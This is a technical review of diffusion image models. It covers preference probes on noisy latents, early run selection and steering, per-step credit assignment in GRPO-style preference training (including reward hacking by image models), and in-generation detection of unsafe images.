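A diffusion transformer cuts the noisy latent into patches and represents each patch, and each piece of the prompt, as a list of numbers called a token. A stack of blocks then updates the tokens. Each block has an attention layer, which computes a query, a key and a value for every token. The layer compares each token's query with the other tokens' keys and adds their values to the token in proportion to how well the query and keys match.

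Feng and colleagues leave the generator unchanged and add 32 extra tokens, the registers. In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the procedure is as follows:

1. The registers start from learned values, which are the same for every image and have no position in it.
2. In each of the first 12 blocks, the registers take in information from the image tokens, the prompt tokens and one another. They reuse the block's frozen keys and values. Only the query calculation is new, and all 12 blocks share it.
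3. The image and prompt tokens take in nothing from the registers, so the generator's velocity stays exactly the same.
4. The registers skip the rest of the block and go on to the next one, keeping what they have collected.
5. A small attention module combines the final registers with averaged activations from blocks 4, 8 and 12. A small network then turns each register into a score, and the result is the average of the 32 scores.

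Removing the registers and using only the averaged activations lowered accuracy by 4.0 percentage points. Reusing the frozen query calculation and sending the registers through the rest of the block each lowered it by about 2.1 points.

The training set has 30,652 prompts with four images each. HPSv3 and ImageReward rank the finished images, and the registers learn to reproduce each ranking from noisy versions, using DiNa-LRM's rule for uncertainty. Both images in a pair get the same noise level t and the same array of noise, so the noise cancels and the difference between the two noisy latents is exactly 1 − t times the difference between the finished ones. Human choices are used directly only in the test, not in training.

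### Accuracy on human choices

The test covers 54,170 pairs from four benchmarks. This table gives the average accuracy over the benchmarks:

| Model | What it scores | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | Finished image | 74.8% |
| PickScore | Finished image | 69.5% |
| ImageReward | Finished image | 65.3% |
| DiNa-LRM, in its own team's test | t = 0.4 | 71.5% |
| Registers on FLUX.1-dev | t = 0.8 | 70.0% |
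| Registers on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | t = 0.8 | 68.3% |
| DiNa-LRM | t = 0.8 | 66.5% |
| Diffusion Probe | t = 0.8 | 65.0% |
| LRM on SDXL | t = 0.8 | 58.0% |
| LRM on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | t = 0.8 | 56.4% |

At t = 0.8, the registers do better on average than ImageReward on finished images, even though ImageReward supplied half of their training labels. Their average lead over DiNa-LRM is under 2 points, and DiNa-LRM is slightly ahead on one benchmark, HPDv2. Results also vary widely between benchmarks, from 78% on HPDv2 to 63% on GenAI-Bench.

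*DRM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest figures for how accuracy falls with noise. The team fine-tuned almost all of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 1.4 million labelled pairs to make a Diffusion-based Reward Model. On the HPDv3 benchmark, the model correctly predicted human preference for 74.0% of pairs without noise, 73.0% at t = 0.50 and 65.1% at t = 0.75. Very little of the usable evidence disappears in the first half of the noise range, and much more in the next quarter.

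The registers score 69.1% on the same benchmark at t = 0.8, but the two results are not directly comparable because Zhang and colleagues train on 512×512 images, while Feng's team works at 1024×1024. By the flat-colour argument, noise at t = 0.75 hides as much of a 512×512 image as noise at t = 0.86 hides of a 1024×1024 image.

Feng and colleagues report that DiNa-LRM's accuracy falls sharply at high noise, while the registers remain accurate. They also compared the registers' rankings of 800 noised images with the reward models' rankings of the clean versions. The Spearman correlation was between 0.76 and 0.83 and changed little between t = 0.2 and t = 0.8.

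DiNa-LRM shows why such curves don't directly measure how much information is left. Its accuracy is highest between t = 0.3 and t = 0.7, and lower on images with no noise. Adding noise to a picture can't add information about it, so the generator's activations are probably most useful for predicting preference at medium noise, where denoising requires determining the image's content and not just removing the last specks. Scoring the same picture at three noise levels together raised average accuracy to 72.5%.

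### Readable does not mean committed

All the accuracies in the table come from finished images with noise added for the test. These may differ from the unfinished images in real runs, because benchmark images can come from other generators and real runs also involve guidance and network errors. The two images in a pair may also differ greatly, for instance because one comes from a much weaker model. Two runs of one model on one prompt usually differ less, and they start from different noise, so they lack the cancellation that helps the registers in training.

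Even perfect accuracy on such pairs would show only that the preference can be predicted from the noised states. Nobody denoised the test states again to see whether they would lead to equally good images. DiNa-LRM repeated the noising, with ten fresh draws for each of 1,000 pairs. At t = 0.8, the less common verdict made up only 6.3% of draws on average. This shows that the probe gives stable answers about the same finished images, but not that the noised states are committed to one outcome.

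To separate the two, a researcher could take one prompt, generate 100 runs with a stochastic sampler, and save the state of each at several noise levels. The researcher would then continue every saved state four times with fresh noise and score all the results, with a reward model or with human raters. Let W be the average variance of the scores among continuations of the same state. Let B be the variance between the states' true averages, which is the variance of the observed averages minus W/4. The share of the variation that the state has already settled is

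B / (B + W)

The best possible probe would predict the average score of the finished images that each unfinished state can lead to. Its correlation with the score of a single finished image would be the square root of the share of score variance that the state explains. A real probe that falls far short of this ceiling is missing information that the state already contains, while one that comes close is limited by choices the model has not made yet.

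If the settled share is 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8. If the scores also follow normal distributions, the best probe would rank 80% of pairs correctly, better than any result in the table. Yet only about 30% of pairs would be committed, meaning that continuations of one run beat those of the other at least 11 times out of 12. Accuracy can therefore be high while most comparisons are still open. The experiment would need many prompts, since some probably settle much earlier than others.

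Guo et al. and Cui et al. partly address this, because their probes work on states from real runs and they compare several seeds for one prompt. But they finish each run only once, so W remains unknown.

### Dropping poor runs early

People who need one good image often generate several and keep the best. A probe can make this cheaper by scoring all the runs early and finishing only the most promising. Guo and colleagues give the cost, relative to finishing every run, as

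η + (1 − η)·K/N

where N is the number of runs, η is the share of steps done before scoring, and K is the number of runs that continue. With five 40-step runs, scored after 8 steps, and one survivor, the total is 5 × 8 + 32 = 72 steps instead of 200, a saving of 64%. But a single run without any selection takes 40 steps, so this still costs nearly twice as much as making one image.

Cui and colleagues measured a similar saving in practice. Choosing among ten seeds took 42.6 seconds with their probe and 147 seconds without it, while one image took 14.7 seconds. The choice raised the average ImageReward score only slightly for FLUX.1-dev, from 1.02 to 1.06, and more for SDXL, from 0.71 to 0.82.

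Guo and colleagues report far larger gains with the same generator, reward model and share of steps, on captions from the same collection. Choosing among ten seeds raised the score from about 0.95 to 1.36, but elsewhere in the paper, choosing among only five raised it from 0.92 to 1.79. These results are hard to reconcile, because more candidates should give a better winner. Depending on which figure is right, early selection raises the score by anywhere from 0.04 to 0.87 points, which is too wide a range to plan around.

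The correlations in these papers don't show how well a probe can choose between seeds for the same prompt. After 20% of the steps (about t = 0.92 for FLUX.1-dev), the correlation with the final ImageReward score is 0.76 for Cui's probe and 0.99 for Guo's. Cui and colleagues calculated theirs over many prompts at once and deliberately chose test images that cover a wide range of quality, both of which tend to raise the figure. If 70% of the variation in scores comes from the prompt, a probe that uses only the prompt can reach a correlation of √0.7 ≈ 0.84 and still be useless for choosing between seeds. Cui's probe already had a correlation of about 0.5 after the first of 25 steps, when the state was nearly pure noise, so the prompt probably contributes a good deal to its predictions.

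The caption may contribute to Guo's figure too, since the correlation was only 0.66 when the team left out a part of the training that ties the probe to the caption. But the caption can't be the whole explanation, because on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large the correlation for the same kind of probe rose from 0.29 after 5% of the steps to 0.78 after 10% and 0.92 after 15%. For a purely aesthetic score, the correlation was still 0.70 after 20%. Guo and colleagues suggest that measures that depend on fine texture become predictable later, which agrees with the order found in the earlier experiments.

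Selection depends on ρ, the correlation between early and final scores among seeds of one prompt. If the scores are normally distributed, finishing all five runs and keeping the best gives an image that scores, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing early gives ρ times that gain, or 0.93 for ρ = 0.8 and 0.58 for ρ = 0.5. The difference is the average loss in score from dropping good runs. The Progressive Seed Pruning paper measures this loss directly, by recording how often the best seed survives when half the candidates are dropped, and how much worse the best survivor is when the best seed is lost.

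Removing runs in stages is safer than keeping only one at the first check, and it adds little computation. With eight 40-step runs, keeping only one after step 8 takes 96 steps in total. Halving the number of runs after steps 8, 12 and 16 takes 112 steps, and the later decisions are based on clearer states.

Some services would want to drop only the runs that look bad, which is worthwhile mainly when failures are common. Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs would end in a poor image, and after 20% of the steps a probe stops 80% of the poor runs and 10% of the good ones. Stopping these 240 runs saves 19% of the computation, but 80 of them would have produced good images, so the computation per good image falls by only 10%. If only 50 runs would end in a poor image, the probe stops 40 of them and 95 good ones, and the computation per good image falls by less than 1%.

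### Steering and training with the same signal

The registers' score can also show how to improve a run. It is a smooth function of the noisy latent, so a computer can calculate the direction in which a small change would raise it fastest. Feng and colleagues add a push in that direction after each ordinary step:

x_{t−Δ} = x_t − Δ·v + α·s·g

Here g is the direction, scaled to a root-mean-square size of 1, and s is the root-mean-square size of the ordinary step Δ·v. Above t = 0.8, the team sets α to 0.30, which makes the push 30% as large as the step. Between 0.8 and 0.2, α is 0.05 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 0.10 for FLUX.1-dev. Below 0.2, the team applies no push, because late corrections help little and can distort fine detail.

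On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, steering raised the average HPSv3 score from 8.55 to 10.70 and took 1.8 times as long as normal generation. A push of the same size along the usual direction of prompt guidance left the score at 8.50, so the gain comes from the direction of the push and not just its size. Evidently, steering can still change preference at high noise, at least as HPSv3 measures it.

Steering only above t = 0.8, which covers 18 of the 42 steps, kept about 80% of the gain and took 1.34 times as long as normal. But the early pushes were also six times as strong as the later ones, which weakens the evidence that early steps are important. A fair comparison would use equal strength in both ranges.

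Zhang and colleagues instead have a stochastic sampler propose several next states at every step, and keep the one their reward model scores highest. With six proposals per step, the HPSv3 score on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 8.95 to 9.49, and generation time rose from 2.9 to 9.8 seconds. The set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison, but calculating a direction should be more efficient than choosing among six random ones.

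Feng and colleagues also use the registers' push to train the generator permanently. The model being trained runs for 10 steps. At each state it visits, a frozen copy of the original model calculates the next state, and the push shifts this into a target. Training moves the trained model's next state towards that target. Every step has its own target, whereas Flow-GRPO uses a single score for the finished image. The method reached the same HPSv3 scores as Flow-GRPO with 14 to 33 times fewer GPU hours.

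HPSv3 also supplied labels for the registers, so it is not an independent measure of the result. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, scores on MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA, two automatic measures of image quality not used in training, were also slightly higher than Flow-GRPO's. On FLUX.1-dev they were lower than Flow-GRPO's, at 74.4 against 75.9 for MUSIQ and 0.648 against 0.697 for CLIP-IQA. The CLIP-IQA score was also below the untrained model's 0.669, although the HPSv3 score had risen from 9.89 to 12.38.

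## Assigning credit to individual steps in preference training

A reward model scores the finished image, but preference training has to adjust every step that led to it. The simplest rule credits every step equally for the final score. This works, but training is slow because each step also receives credit and blame for what happened at the others. Newer methods distribute the credit unevenly, and researchers disagree about whether the early, middle or late steps deserve most of it. So far, these methods have mainly sped up training, and their gains in the final result are smaller and less certain.

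### One score for every step

Reinforcement learning treats generation as a sequence of decisions. At each step, the model starts from a noisy latent, a noise level and a prompt, and its decision is the next latent. The reward arrives only at the end. With the stochastic sampler of Flow-GRPO, the next latent is

μ + σ·√Δ·ε

where the network's velocity determines μ, Δ is the length of the step, ε is fresh noise, and σ = a·√(t/(1 − t)) sets the strength of the noise. Training can make an outcome more likely by moving μ towards it.

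GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) compares a group of images made from the same prompt to determine which outcomes to favour. An image's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training moves μ towards the latent that the run reached if the advantage is positive, and away from it if the advantage is negative. A cap on the size of each update keeps training stable, often together with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, a similar method from the same month, both give every step of a run the same advantage.

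Savani and colleagues object that giving every step the same credit rewards mistakes that later steps repair. Suppose the image in a five-step run scores 0.20 at the start and 0.55, 0.45, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 after the successive steps. If the final scores in the group average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the run has an advantage of 1. All five steps receive that advantage, including the second, which made the image worse.

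Over many runs, this matters less than the example suggests. The noise at each step is independent of the noise at the others, so the other steps' effects on the score average out. A choice that usually lowers the final score gets negative credit on average, and a choice that later steps always repair doesn't harm the final image. The main drawback of the uniform rule is random error. If ten steps contribute equally and independently to the differences in score, each explains only 10% of the variance, and the other 90% is noise when estimating that step's effect. Averaging out this noise takes many images.

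### Crediting the improvement at each step

The method of Savani and colleagues, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, gives each step credit for its own improvement:

1. Generate a group of images from one prompt and one starting noise, using ten stochastic steps.
2. From every intermediate latent, finish the image quickly with five deterministic substeps, and score the result.
3. Calculate each step's gain, which is the score after the step minus the score before it.
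4. Subtract the average of all gains in the group, over all runs and all steps, and divide by their standard deviation.
5. Use the result as that step's advantage.

In the example, the gains are 0.35, −0.10, 0.35, 0.05 and 0.05. They add up to 0.70, the difference between the first and last scores. Since all runs in a group share the starting noise, they also share the first score, so the run with the largest total gain has the best final image.

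If the whole group has the same average gain (0.14) and standard deviation (0.18) as this run, the advantages are 1.17, −1.33, 1.17, −0.50 and −0.50. The last two steps improved the image, but they get negative credit because they improved it by less than the average step. Shifting a step's credit by the same amount in every run doesn't change the expected update, but it does add random error. Savani and colleagues tried subtracting a running average for each step separately, but found no significant improvement.

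Normalising over all steps together preserves the differences in size between early and late gains, whereas normalising each step separately would make a tiny difference at a late step count as much as a large one at an early step. In the team's test, training with separate normalisation reached a similar final reward but took longer.

One weakness of plain gains is that a step gets no credit for making later improvements possible. If each step also received all the gains that follow it, the credits in the example would be 0.70, 0.35, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05. Each credit is the final score minus the score just before the step, so this is the uniform rule with a different comparison point for each step. Savani and colleagues tried a version that discounts later gains by 5% per step. It would change the second step's credit in the example from −0.10 to +0.32, but in training it performed no better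 than plain gains. This suggests that the method's advantage comes mainly from reducing random error, not from penalizing mistakes that later steps repair.

The paper also cites a proof that maximising immediate gains is nearly optimal if the score never falls along the way and the gains satisfy a condition of diminishing returns. The team did not verify these conditions, and the scores in the paper's opening example fall and recover.

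Savani and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore as the reward and then tested it on GenEval:

| GenEval score | Before training | Uniform credit | Stepwise gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, guidance 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Overall, guidance 4.5 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Counting, guidance 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Position, guidance 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

At guidance 4.5, the stepwise method is ahead by 0.03, mostly because it does better on counting and position, which depend on layout. At guidance 1.0 the two methods tie, so the table is weak evidence that the stepwise method produces a better final model.

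The evidence for faster training is stronger. The stepwise method needed fewer training iterations in all four combinations of reward and dataset, and reached a higher final reward in three. Generation took 1.8 times as long per iteration with PickScore and 3.8 times as long with ImageReward, but the team reports that the method still reached the same reward in 20–40% less time overall. When training mainly rewarded legible text, uniform training became unstable after about 500 iterations, while stepwise training kept improving.

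The extra scoring may require less computation than the main paper implies. The paper describes estimates from one to three substeps as too noisy, but in the supplement, two, five and eight substeps give similar results.

The team also replaced the sampler, because images from Flow-GRPO's stochastic sampler look noisy, which makes the reward model's scores less reliable. The noise is a real problem, but the paper overstates it by giving one term of the sampler the wrong sign. For a step from t = 0.5 to 0.4 at the usual noise setting, the paper's formula implies 57% too much noise variance. With the correct sign, the excess is 8%. Stepwise credit still performed better when both methods used the cleaner sampler.

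### Adding noise at only one step

Another way to find out what a step contributed is to make it the only random step. *TempFlow-GRPO* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2025) and *Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2025) both run the deterministic sampler up to a chosen step, branch there with different draws of noise, and finish each branch deterministically. Any difference in score between the branches must come from the noise at that step. The reward model also scores finished images rather than estimates of them.

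He and colleagues used this to measure how much each step matters, with 200 prompts and 24 images per prompt. The standard deviation of PickScore was highest when the noise entered at steps 0 to 2 and close to zero when it entered at steps 6 to 8. In a ten-step run with a shift of 3, these ranges correspond to noise levels above about 0.88 and below about 0.67, respectively. This fits the earlier finding that human preference is almost as predictable at t = 0.5 as in the finished image.

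TempFlow-GRPO branches at every step and weights each step's update by the amount of noise the sampler injects there, σ·√Δ. The reason lies in how the network learns from noise. For a given advantage, a step changes the network in proportion to

√(Δ·(1 − t)/t)

With evenly spaced steps, this is nine times as large at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9. Multiplying it by the injected noise leaves a weight proportional to Δ alone, so evenly spaced steps all get the same weight.

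The weighting used by He and colleagues therefore mainly removes a bias towards late steps, although they describe it as prioritising early ones. With a shift of 3, steps near the end are still up to nine times as long as those near the start, and have proportionally more weight.

Most of this tilt comes from normalising each step's scores separately, which makes the small differences at late steps as large as those at early steps. Under the uniform rule, the tilt roughly cancels on average because a step that injects little noise also has little effect on the shared score. But the random error doesn't cancel, and it is largest at low noise. Reducing the weight of late steps should therefore help in both cases.

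He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using GenEval's checker as the reward. In a comparison after 1,200 training steps, weighting by noise raised the score from 0.82 to 0.92, while branching raised it by only about 0.05. The full method reached 0.97 after 3,800 steps. Flow-GRPO, which credits all steps equally, was at 0.88 by then but reached 0.95 after 5,600 steps, so uniform credit can evidently come close to the full method's score with more training.

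Savani and colleagues report that 400 GPU hours of training on GenEval brought their method to 0.87 and Flow-GRPO to 0.72. Flow-GRPO later reaches 0.95, so 0.72 can't be its limit, and the gap is better read as a difference in training speed.

Zhou and colleagues' method, Granular-GRPO, branches only in the first half of the run, where they expect noise to influence the image most. They trained FLUX.1-dev with 16 steps and a shift of 3, so the first half covers noise levels from 1.0 to 0.75. They also noticed that the number of steps the sampler takes to finish the branches changes fine details, which can change how the branches rank. They therefore finish each branch three times, using every remaining step, every second one and every third one, and add up the advantages.

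| Training on HPS and CLIP | HPS | CLIP | ImageReward (not used in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev before training | 0.305 | 0.388 | 1.040 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.331 | 0.389 | 1.128 |
| MixGRPO | 0.363 | 0.399 | 1.436 |
| Granular-GRPO | 0.376 | 0.406 | 1.483 |

MixGRPO, an earlier method, uses the stochastic sampler for part of the run and the deterministic one for the rest. It already achieves most of the improvement over DanceGRPO, so confining the randomness to part of the run seems to matter more than isolating a single step. *FlowSE-GRPO* (2026) applies the same idea to cleaning up recorded speech, adding random noise and training only within a window of early steps.

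Branching takes a lot of computation because every branch has to run to the end. With 16 steps and 12 branches at each of eight branching points, finishing all the branches takes about 1,100 network runs, compared with 192 for 12 ordinary images. Branching does produce eight groups of scores instead of one. Savani and colleagues ran TempFlow-GRPO's code and found that their own method was about 1.5 times as fast per pass through the data.

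### Crediting steps by similarity to the finished image

A less compute-intensive approach divides the final score among the steps according to how much closer each one brings the latent to its final state. In *Step-level Reward for Free in RL-based T2I Diffusion Model Fine-tuning*, Liao, Wei and colleagues (2025) measure closeness by cosine similarity, average it over windows of five steps, and give each window a share of the reward in proportion to its increase in similarity. Their method, CoCA, needs no extra images or scoring.

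On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an aesthetic reward, CoCA reached 7.58 on the training prompts. DDPO, an older method that gives every step equal credit, reached 7.11, and the original model scored 5.57. On prompts not used in training, the scores were 7.41, 6.83 and 5.63, in the same order.

It is doubtful, though, that these shares measure what a step contributed. If the latent is a blend of the final image and independent noise, and both have a variance of 1, its similarity to the final image is

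(1 − t) / √((1 − t)² + t²)

This depends only on the noise level, so a good image and a bad one get nearly the same shares. The formula gives these shares for each quarter of a run:

| Quarter of the run | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Even steps | Shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18% | 32% | 11% |
| Second | 31% | 39% | 21% |
| Third | 32% | 24% | 39% |
| Last | 19% | 5% | 29% |

The rule is meant to measure each step's contribution, but it is close to a fixed weighting that favours the middle of the run on one schedule and the second half on another. Liao and colleagues give the importance of early steps as the reason for the method. Their update formula would favour those steps, since it credits each step with its own share and all later shares, but their normalised reward uses only the step's own share.

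They also claim to prove that redistributing the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The theorem they rely on requires the added reward to come from a function of the current state. Their function includes the score of the finished image, which the current state doesn't determine when the sampler is stochastic, so the proof doesn't hold. The experiments still show that the weighting can help.

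Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Credit the Right Steps*, use almost the same step weights in a method called OTCA and combine them with a way of balancing several rewards. For each image, the method looks for a mixture of rewards that keeps conflicting advantages from pushing the model too far in one direction. They describe the mixture as changing from step to step, which would make sense if layout and texture need different rewards, but in their formulas it depends only on the image, not on the step.

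In tests on FLUX.1-dev, the step weights alone raised ImageReward, which was not part of the training, from 1.10 to 1.26. The full method raised it to only 1.20 but scored higher on the other four measures. DanceGRPO lowered ImageReward to 1.02 while raising the aesthetic score from 6.25 to 6.89, compared with 6.60 for OTCA. Balancing the rewards therefore seems to prevent one of them from dominating, while somewhat reducing the gain in that reward.

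### Leaving out the beginning and the end

Two methods from overlapping teams led by Renye Yan apply the preference reward in the middle of the denoising run. One of them, AdaScope (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Do Less, Achieve More*), skips the early steps because the image is still so unsettled that the final score is weak evidence about them. Training starts at the step where CLIP's measure of how well the estimated clean image matches the prompt stops changing erratically, and ends where the estimate's reward levels off.

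With AdaScope, training covered steps 5.3 to 31.8 on average, or roughly t = 0.89 to 0.51 in a standard 50-step run of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Adding AdaScope to four existing training methods cut the time per batch by 34–42%. With DDPO, the time to reach a PickScore of 22 fell from 13.2 hours to 5.4. Training was less effective with a fixed window that had nearly the same average limits than with the adaptive one, so the best range probably varies with the prompt.

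The argument for stopping early is that it limits reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward model instead of making better images. Late in a run, the composition and objects are settled, so training can raise the score only by changing texture, contrast and other fine detail. Yan and colleagues argue that the remaining improvements are small and that the model overfits to details the reward model scores highly, such as exaggerated contrast or sharpness. Normalising each step separately makes this worse, because it magnifies score differences that may be little more than reward-model error.

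The results are consistent with this. At equal reward, AdaScope produced more varied images in all eight comparisons. For DDPO at a PickScore of 22, it raised the average perceptual difference between images (LPIPS) from 0.624 to 0.679. But AdaScope skips early steps as well as late ones and reaches the same reward with less training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from skipping the late steps.

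Leaving out the later steps is also not enough to prevent reward hacking. When Zhou and colleagues trained only the first half of the run, with HPS as the sole reward, HPS rose from 0.305 to 0.385. But CLIP fell from 0.388 to 0.355, and UnifiedReward, another reward model not used in training, fell from 3.62 to 3.49. A model can exploit a reward through composition and subject matter too. Adding CLIP to the training reward reversed both declines.

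Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, keep training throughout the run but change the aim. Their method, SGPO, uses three stages:

| Stage | When it begins | What training encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Start of the run | Moving quickly away from the starting noise |
| Middle | When the signal-to-noise trend stabilises | A high preference score, with some exploration for variety |
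| Late | When CLIP's match with the prompt stabilises | Stable convergence, without further changes for the sake of the reward |

They report an average improvement of about 27% in reward scores and 8.5% in diversity. The early aim is questionable, however, because a latent can move just as far from the starting noise towards a bad layout as towards a good one, so distance doesn't indicate quality. If users care about layout, training with this aim misses the best opportunity to influence it.

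### Why the methods disagree

Part of the disagreement disappears when the methods use the same clock:

| Method | Where the credit goes | Noise levels, where known | Model | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | Equal advantage for every step | Whole run | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval, PickScore |
| Stepwise-Flow-GRPO | Steps with large gains, mostly early | Whole run | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore, ImageReward and others |
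| TempFlow-GRPO | In proportion to step length, after correction | Whole run | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1-dev | GenEval, PickScore, HPSv3 |
| Granular-GRPO | First half of the steps | 1.0–0.75 | FLUX.1-dev | HPS, CLIP |
| CoCA | Steps with the largest rise in similarity, mostly middle | Whole run | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Aesthetic score, PickScore and others |
| OTCA | The same, later with a shifted schedule | Whole run | FLUX.1-dev | CLIP, HPS, aesthetic score |
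| AdaScope | Middle steps | About 0.89–0.51 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Aesthetic score, PickScore |

Granular-GRPO counts as an early-step method and AdaScope as a middle-step method, but both train steps between t = 0.89 and t = 0.75. About half the steps that Granular-GRPO trains fall in that range. The two methods differ in how they treat the steps before and after it.

The choice of reward probably explains much of the rest. In the earlier experiments with Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses the same schedule as 1.5, the setting and size of a car settled between t = 0.93 and 0.91. AdaScope typically starts after that. This matters little when the prompts name a single animal and the reward is for attractive pictures, as in many of the team's tests. For GenEval's counting and position tests, starting that late could exclude the steps that matter most. A fair test would train the same model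 with each kind of reward on each range of noise levels, for the same number of updates.

Exploration noise also affects which steps look important. The following figures are for ten evenly spaced steps at the teams' usual settings:

| Noise level | Injected noise, Flow-GRPO | Injected noise, cleaner sampler of Savani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

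With the Flow-GRPO sampler, an early step gets nine times as much noise as a late one, so it would produce larger differences in score even if the image were equally sensitive at both. He et al. found that the spread in scores closely follows the injected noise and took this as a reason to weight steps by noise. But a sampler that disturbs early steps more would produce the same pattern. Injecting equal noise at every step would show how much of the difference comes from the model. The cleaner sampler comes closer to equal noise across the early and middle steps. Its noise formula peaks near t = 0.7 and gives zero at t = 1, so the paper's main text is wrong to say that the noise is greatest at t = 1.

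Normalisation can reverse which steps a method appears to weight most heavily, as TempFlow-GRPO shows. Equal credit for all steps can mean equal advantages, equal changes to the network or equal effects on the image, which are three different rules. A rule that gives each step the same weight also gives more total weight to the noise levels where the schedule has the most steps.

### Large gains without decisions

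A more basic objection to gain-based credit is that an estimate's score can rise at an early step just because the image has become clear enough for the reward model to judge, even if nothing about the final image was settled at that step. In a deterministic run, for example, the final image is settled before the first step, but the score of the clean-image estimate still rises as the estimate sharpens. A gain-based method would therefore attribute large contributions to steps that settled nothing.

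CoCA's experiments suggest this is a practical problem. Liao and colleagues tried replacing similarity with the reward of the predicted clean image, and the aesthetic score fell to 6.68, below the 7.10 they got with no redistribution. They conclude that the reward model cannot reliably judge poor intermediate images.

Savani and colleagues partly avoid this by finishing each image with five substeps before scoring it. If the substeps reproduced the deterministic path exactly, a deterministic step would leave the finished image unchanged and have a gain of zero, so any gain or loss would come from the randomness added at that step. Five substeps only approximate that path, and they are least accurate at the start, where they have the most noise to remove. Some of the large early gains the team measured may therefore be improvements in the preview.

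The part of the gain that all runs share does little harm because it cancels on average, but differences between runs are more serious. Suppose two runs end in equally good images, but the preview becomes clear two steps earlier in one of them. That run gets more credit at the early steps and less at the later ones, though the totals are the same. Because training rewards each step only for its own gain, the model learns to make the preview clear sooner. This could push it to settle on an image earlier and produce less varied images. Scoring deterministic runs with this method would measure the problem directly, since any gain there must come from the preview. Branching avoids the problem by comparing only finished images.

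Stepwise-Flow-GRPO and Granular-GRPO use the same starting noise for every image in a group, so the noise can't receive credit for a good result, even though it largely determines the composition when the sampler is deterministic. This makes sense because the model doesn't choose the starting noise. The noise always comes from the same normal distribution, so training can't make favorable noise more likely and can only improve what the model does with the noise it gets. If the images in a group start from different noise, the steps get credit for differences that the noise caused.

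Sharing the starting noise, however, reduces the range of compositions the group explores. He et al. compared several ways of dividing 24 images between starting noises and branches. More starting noises made training faster at first, while more branches gave better results later. They settled on four starting noises with six branches each, and compared each branch only with others from the same starting noise.

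### Choosing a rule

Since the best weighting depends on the model, reward and schedule, it makes sense to measure how much each step affects the reward before choosing one. A developer can branch at each step with the same amount of noise, finish the images deterministically, and record how much the reward varies. Steps where it varies no more than the reward model's error provide little training signal. For a reward based on counting or position, the steps above t = 0.9 probably need to stay in training. For general attractiveness, a window like AdaScope's is a reasonable starting point and saves time.

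Branching gives the cleanest credit if there is enough compute for it. Crediting each step by its gain takes less compute, but each preview must be sharp enough to score. Weighting the uniform rule by injected noise takes even less because it needs no extra images, and in He and colleagues' GenEval test it helped more than branching did. Any of these methods should be compared with uniform credit at equal computing time, because one iteration of a finer method can take several times as long.

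Several signs suggest that a rule is failing:

- The training reward rises while a reward model that had no part in training falls. This is the clearest sign of reward hacking, and it can happen with early-step training too.
- Images from the same prompt become more alike at the same reward.
- The scores of early previews improve but those of finished images do not, which means that the model is learning to look clear sooner.
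- Late steps account for most of the change to the network even though branching there hardly affects the score. The normalisation is then probably magnifying noise.
- The improvement disappears when the model generates with more steps than it used in training. Granular-GRPO kept its lead over DanceGRPO and MixGRPO at 10 and 20 steps after training with 16, but a rule tied to step numbers could easily fail this test.

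## Detecting unsafe content during generation

A service can check for unsafe content in the prompt, in the unfinished image during generation, or in the finished image. Checks during generation catch most unsafe requests within the first 10–40% of the steps, but much of their early success seems to come from the prompt rather than the unfinished image. They also raise false alarms, and when misuse is rare, most of the runs they stop would have produced harmless images.

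### What each check can see

A prompt filter takes almost no compute and works before generation starts, but it gives the same answer for every image the model might make from a prompt. Liu, Zhang and Long (2026), in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, examined ten images per prompt from I2P, a collection of 4,703 risky prompts from real users. At least one of the ten was unsafe for 83% of the prompts, but only 32% of all the images were unsafe. Attackers can also disguise a request in wording that the filter misses and the generator still follows.

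A classifier run on the finished image can use everything a viewer would see, including small symbols and lettering, regardless of the prompt's wording. But the service must generate the whole image before it can reject it. A check during generation uses the noisy latent and the network's internal activity, which reflect both the prompt and the partly formed image. If the check flags the image, the service can skip the remaining steps.

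Each of these checks has a detection rate, which is the share of unsafe cases it flags, and a false-alarm rate, which is the share of safe cases it flags. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both.

### In-Generation Detection

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, built the simplest of the detectors, In-Generation Detection (IGD), for Stable Diffusion 1.5:

1. Run the first 5 of 50 steps, to about t = 0.89.
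2. Take the noise that the network predicts at the fifth step and flatten it into one long list of numbers.
3. Feed the list to a small five-layer network, which answers "safe" or "unsafe".
4. Stop the run if the answer is "unsafe", and otherwise continue it unchanged.

The training set had 1,400 I2P prompts from seven categories of harm and 1,400 captions of everyday photographs from the COCO collection. On 647 new prompts of each kind, IGD was right 91% of the time, but to catch 95% of the unsafe prompts, it had to flag 26% of the safe ones. On disguised sexual prompts from five attack methods, its accuracy was 94%, and it had to flag 7% of the safe prompts to catch 95% of the unsafe ones. If IGD flags an image at step 5, the remaining 90% of the steps can be skipped. IGD was about as accurate with Stable Diffusion 1.4 as with 2.1, but these models are closely related.

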